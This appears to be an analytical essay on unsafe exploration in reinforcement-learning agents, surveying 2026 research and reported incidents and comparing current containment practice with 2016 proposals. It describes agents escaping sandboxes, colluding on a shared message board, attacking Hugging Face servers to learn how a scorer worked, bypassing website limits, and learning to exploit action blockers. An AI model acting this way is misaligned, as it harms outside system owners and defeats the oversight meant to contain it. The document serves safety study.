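In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard RL textbook, argued that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They said that language models had learned a great deal from human writing, but that developers were running out of good new text and imitation could not produce discoveries that people had not yet made. One of their examples was DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million more by trial and error.

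Silver and Sutton wanted to extend the approach from proofs, where a mistake harms nobody, to agents that act in the world for months or years and take their rewards from measurements such as a user's heart rate or exam results. A health agent of this kind has to give its user advice to find out whether the advice works. It would also learn from one long stream of experience instead of short episodes, much as Ray had predicted in his exchange with Hubinger and Shah, so no reset would undo its mistakes.

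Silver and Sutton acknowledged that people would have fewer chances to intervene with such agents, but they also expected some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can notice that people are unhappy and change its behaviour, and designers can gradually correct a faulty reward. The time needed for real-world trials, such as drug trials, also slows the agent down. The first two benefits come only after something has gone wrong, so they help with small, visible harms but can't prevent permanent ones.

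Other researchers think that today's agents explore too little. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, found that agents trained only to finish tasks act on what they already know and examine little of an unfamiliar environment. They therefore reward exploration directly. For each simulated household, science lab or crafting game, they list M checkpoints, such as places, objects and the uses of those objects, and pay the agent

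(number of checkpoints discovered) / M.

Agents trained partly on a reward for the fraction of checkpoints they found explored more widely and did better on later tasks. This reward is a new version of the exploration bonus, and it doesn't penalize damage. An agent that finds 18 of 20 checkpoints scores 0.9 even if it breaks something. That is harmless in a text game, but on a company's computers, learning what the delete command does would be an obvious checkpoint, so an agent could be rewarded for running it.

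### Probing that earned reward in training

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began RL training for several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI describes what the agents did in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report.

On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online documents and the environment had no internet access. The agent kept trying for a long time, and its attempts included a failed attack on a shared internal service. Four days later another agent, which also lacked a file, left a note on the same service asking any other agent to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission.

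Some behaviour of this kind earned reward during training. In one task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no control for setting the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that it had far more power over its machine than anyone had intended, and used that power to change the time, which earned it the reward. OpenAI later reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that such out-of-bounds probing had become more common during one training run, which contributed to the model that did most of the damage in July.

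These events fit the original meaning of unsafe exploration better than anything else in this period. The training algorithm explores across episodes by sampling many attempts at each task and reinforcing the ones that earn reward. If a task can't be done legitimately, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds by breaking a rule, that attempt is the only one the algorithm can reinforce. The agent doesn't need random moves to find it, because a capable model's ordinary attempts already include some ingenious ones.

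The engineering was also at fault, because OpenAI had set tasks that the agents could not solve as intended and had rewarded results without checking how the agents got them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would have classed the second fault as reward hacking, which it treated as a separate problem from safe exploration. In this case, the agents found the loophole by exploring and returned to it because doing so earned reward.

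### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested the same research model on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards in its products, to measure what the model could do. Between 8 and 13 July, agents reached the internet and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

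*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is the main outside account. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

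The agents did most of this deliberately, in pursuit of a goal. Agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one called the attack "arguably unauthorized" before continuing. According to METR, they joined mainly because they expected the group's research on cheating to be useful and because they tended to help their peers. OpenAI found other agents that refused. This was not an accident by Hubinger's definition, because the agents did what they meant to do. A method such as SOOPER, which makes an agent more cautious where it is uncertain, would probably not have stopped agents that had already described their actions as out of bounds.

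The agents nevertheless pursued the goal by exploring. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they broke into another company's servers mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so what they were trying to learn made no difference to their scores.

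METR also describes agents that ruined their own attempts in order to collect information for other agents, which it calls self-risking experiments. Some agents acted as recruiters and looked for peers with little of their budget left, which had less to lose. Hubinger and Shah had not anticipated in the debate of 2019 and 2020 that agents would explore this way without a designer asking them to. They had assumed that exploration across episodes comes from the training algorithm, since a policy gains nothing by sacrificing its present run for later ones.

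Impossible tasks mattered here as well. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as a solved one.

People had several chances to intervene. An internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the evaluation, and the people on call advised that it could continue. The shared service failed on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, and the tests resumed three days later. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. Amodei and colleagues had worried that human oversight would fail because agents would ask too many questions, but at OpenAI people received the warnings and did not understand what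 they meant.

It is less clear how far the training in May and June caused the attack in July. OpenAI writes that rewarded probing "may have contributed". METR had earlier proposed, according to The Decoder, that investigators try to trace misbehaviour to particular RL runs, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose. The evidence for the link therefore comes from OpenAI's analysis of its own data.

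An experiment at Anthropic makes the link more plausible. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained on 80 real RL environments where it could cheat. They then tested it in scenarios where a second language model invented the result of every action, so its actions had no real effects. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far. Rewarding cheating can evidently produce this behaviour, though the experiment doesn't show whether it did so at OpenAI.

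### Real websites that looked like simulations

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on a later search through Anthropic's records. One model had attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

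An engineering fault explains more in Anthropic's case than in OpenAI's, since Anthropic's models had no barrier to get past. But Anthropic also blames the models. It suspects them of motivated reasoning, in which they interpreted signs that the internet was real in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. It also calls them reckless for taking harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute supports the charge of recklessness. The Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

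These cases expose a weakness in the advice to let agents make their mistakes in simulation. An agent that thinks it is in a simulator has little reason to be careful. Engineers know when they move a robot out of a simulator, but in these cases the testers did not know that the targets were real, and the models may not have known either. Anthropic now asks testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, so that the limits still apply if the configuration is wrong.

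Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers milder behaviour on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

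Some of these events happened in tests and others while Anthropic's staff were using Claude, and Anthropic does not attribute any of them to RL training. Claude seems to have evaded limits to complete a task. The incident with the form could have been a mistake by a model that took a live page for a test page, but outsiders cannot tell because Anthropic withheld most details to protect the organisations involved. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations. This protects website owners but makes the evaluations somewhat less realistic.

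### Isolation, monitoring and blocked actions

After the incidents, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic stopped using its riskier RL environments for several weeks. Before the incidents, it had already discarded three days of one model's training in February after seeing signs of reward hacking, and in April it had frozen its environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

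OpenAI's new rules put high-risk code behind two independent layers of network isolation, so a failure in one layer should no longer be enough to let the code out. The rules also require automatic monitoring of the more capable models' written reasoning during all RL training with tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that its present monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitors would have worked, because researchers improved their monitoring techniques using lessons from the incident.

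In Anthropic's internal tests, a program checks each of an agent's actions before it runs. If the agent seems to be trying to escape, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It works much like Saunders and colleagues' Blocker, whose mistakes one agent learned to exploit during training. Anthropic faced the same danger when it added a similar program to RL training, and says it modified that program to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

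OpenAI is also changing its rewards, and some of its graders now give credit to an agent that recognises a broken task and asks for clarification or stops. This reduces the pressure to break the rules on impossible tasks, because breaking them is no longer the only way to earn reward.

### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, revived the idea of reversibility in November 2026. They sort an agent's possible actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom it should have with each:

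| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action has no outside effect | Act freely |
| R1 | Writing back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action that gives an acceptable substitute at a known cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
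| R4 | No recovery is possible | Never act without explicit permission |

An action the software does not recognise counts as R4. So does a message to an outsider, even if the agent can delete it, because the recipient may already have read it.

This scheme lets an agent take a useful irreversible action if a person agrees, which Moldovan and Abbeel's definition does not allow. Gavšin's designers had to foresee such actions, but this scheme requires only that someone be available to answer. Waghmare and Sufi cite two RL papers on resets and side effects, but not Gavšin or Moldovan and Abbeel.

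Their experiments showed that returning a shared system to its starting point can itself do damage, a problem that a rover alone on Mars does not have. They let an agent edit a file, had someone else edit another paragraph, and then undid the agent's change by restoring the saved copy. Restoring the copy erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test, but merging the changes preserved it. If both edits were on the same line, the merging program left the file unchanged and the conflict to be resolved later.

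Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when their software would have asked for permission. In 29 of these runs, the agent followed instructions planted by an attacker, and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The software would have stopped to ask in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. All 11 extra cases depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way for the agent to leak data it has already read, rather than as ordinary reading.

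The drawback is frequent interruption. The software would have raised 1,904 questions across 1,209 ordinary runs, or about 1.6 per run. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a question, so about 85% would have needed a person to respond. The labels are also uncertain. One of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, agreed with 75, and placed most of the others in a higher class.

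### Learning safety rules from one-bit warnings

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* tested in April 2026 whether an agent that had never seen a list of dangers could work them out from a few warnings. The agent was an ordinary language model whose weights never changed, and the test used five of DeepMind's gridworlds. The model planned a whole episode, and a program then reported the reward and marked each dangerous step without giving a reason. There were three rounds of three episodes. After each round, the model wrote a short list of rules, which was all it kept for the next one.

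In one grid, a box blocks the direct route to the goal, and pushing it into a corner can't be undone. The direct route earns 45 points, but only 35 on a hidden score that includes the damage. A detour earns 43 on both. Without warnings, both models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, kept pushing the box into the corner. With warnings, both usually learned to take the detour. Claude's rule was that entering the box's square was dangerous from the north and safe from the west.

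Results varied more in a grid where a supervisor, when present, punishes the agent for taking a shortcut. Gemini learned to avoid the shortcut every time and reached a hidden score of 41. Claude's hidden scores ranged from 17 to 41, with a median of 25. In five text versions of the problems, including a database migration and a software release, both models had stopped triggering warnings by the last round.

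In one detailed record of this learning, Claude triggered 11 warnings in the first round of 15 episodes across the five grids, and none in the next two rounds. The standard RL algorithms of 2017 had entered the water more than 100 times in another of DeepMind's grids. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but it supports Ray's view that an agent that learns from fewer collisions is safer as well as more capable. Claude could learn with so few warnings because it already knew a good deal about boxes and corners.

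The experiment provides weaker evidence than it seems to for its most striking claim, that an agent which reflects on reward alone becomes less safe. In the comparison without warnings, the program reported "No safety warnings" after every episode, even the dangerous ones, which falsely assured the agent that its plan was safe. Under these conditions, Claude switched from the safe direction to the unsafe one in a boat race, but its visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so this looks more like a bad strategy than the pursuit of reward at the expense of safety.

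When half of all harmless steps also produced a warning, the average hidden score fell by only 15%, although it fell by 59% in the grid with the supervisor. Nobody tested missed warnings, which are probably worse because the agent would assume that a step without a warning was safe. The agent also learns about a danger only by running into it. Eleven mistakes do no real harm on a grid, but in a real database migration the first mistake could destroy the only copy of the data.

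### The routes of 2016 and present practice

Each of the six routes that Amodei and colleagues described has a counterpart in the way companies now handle agents:

| Route in 2016 | Nearest practice in 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Give rare disasters more weight in the objective | Graders that penalise unsafe actions and reward safe stopping | They score kinds of behaviour and do not measure the worst outcomes |
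| Learn from demonstrations | Pretraining on human text, with added material on safe use of tools | Few of the people who wrote the text were demonstrating an agent's job |
| Explore in simulation | Sandboxes, and tests in which a second model invents the results | A sandbox runs on real machines, so an escape has real effects |
| Explore only where the worst action is tolerable | Network isolation, and free action in classes R0 and R1 | A capable agent may look for a way across the boundary |
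| Let a trusted policy check each action | Programs that review or block actions before they run | They can stop an agent but have no policy for repairing the situation |
| Ask a person before taking risks | Permission requests, and alerts to staff | Requests are frequent, and staff can misjudge an alert |

The resemblance is closest for simulation and checks on individual actions. But the companies adopted these measures mainly to contain agents that might misbehave, and containment works the same way whether an agent is exploring, making a mistake or trying to cheat. In 2016, the aim was to build agents that would predict and avoid danger themselves.

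Without a backup policy, stopping an agent can be unsafe. Hans and colleagues' turbine had a controller to bring it back to safe operation, whereas a monitor that stops a language model agent only ends the task. Ending the task is usually safe in a test, but in the middle of moving a company's database, it could leave half the records in the old system and half in the new one.

### What has no clear successor

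No developer's account of these incidents gives the total harm that its agents did over a training run, which Safety Gym's cost rate was meant to measure. The closest figure is OpenAI's graph of how often agents probed beyond their limits during part of one run. It shows that the behaviour became more common, but calculating a total would also require the number of attempts. Anthropic's figure of more than 10% counts flawed environments and doesn't measure what the agents did in them.

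Omitting the total makes sense for researchers who want to know whether a model is becoming misaligned, since they can see that from a rising rate. But the owner of a website that agents keep probing would care about the total.

Neither company has published a limit on harm set before training begins, as constrained RL requires. OpenAI comes closest, as it plans to use thresholds to decide whether to contain a problem at once, correct it during training or leave it until the next run. The thresholds depend on how severe a violation is, so a long series of minor violations might never reach one.

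Practical guides to RL training reflect the same priorities. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) includes a chart for diagnosing problems in a training run. Its eight entries include a reward stuck at zero, irreproducible scores and insufficient memory. All eight concern learning, measurement or hardware, and none covers an agent that has damaged someone else's system.

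The test of foresight that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 has no obvious successor either. They wanted a varied set of environments in which a careful agent could recognise a new kind of catastrophe before causing one. The one-bit experiment comes close, but it scores the agent after the agent has learned from warnings what to avoid. Only the first round, before any warning, measures foresight, and in that round Claude did something dangerous in four of the five grids.
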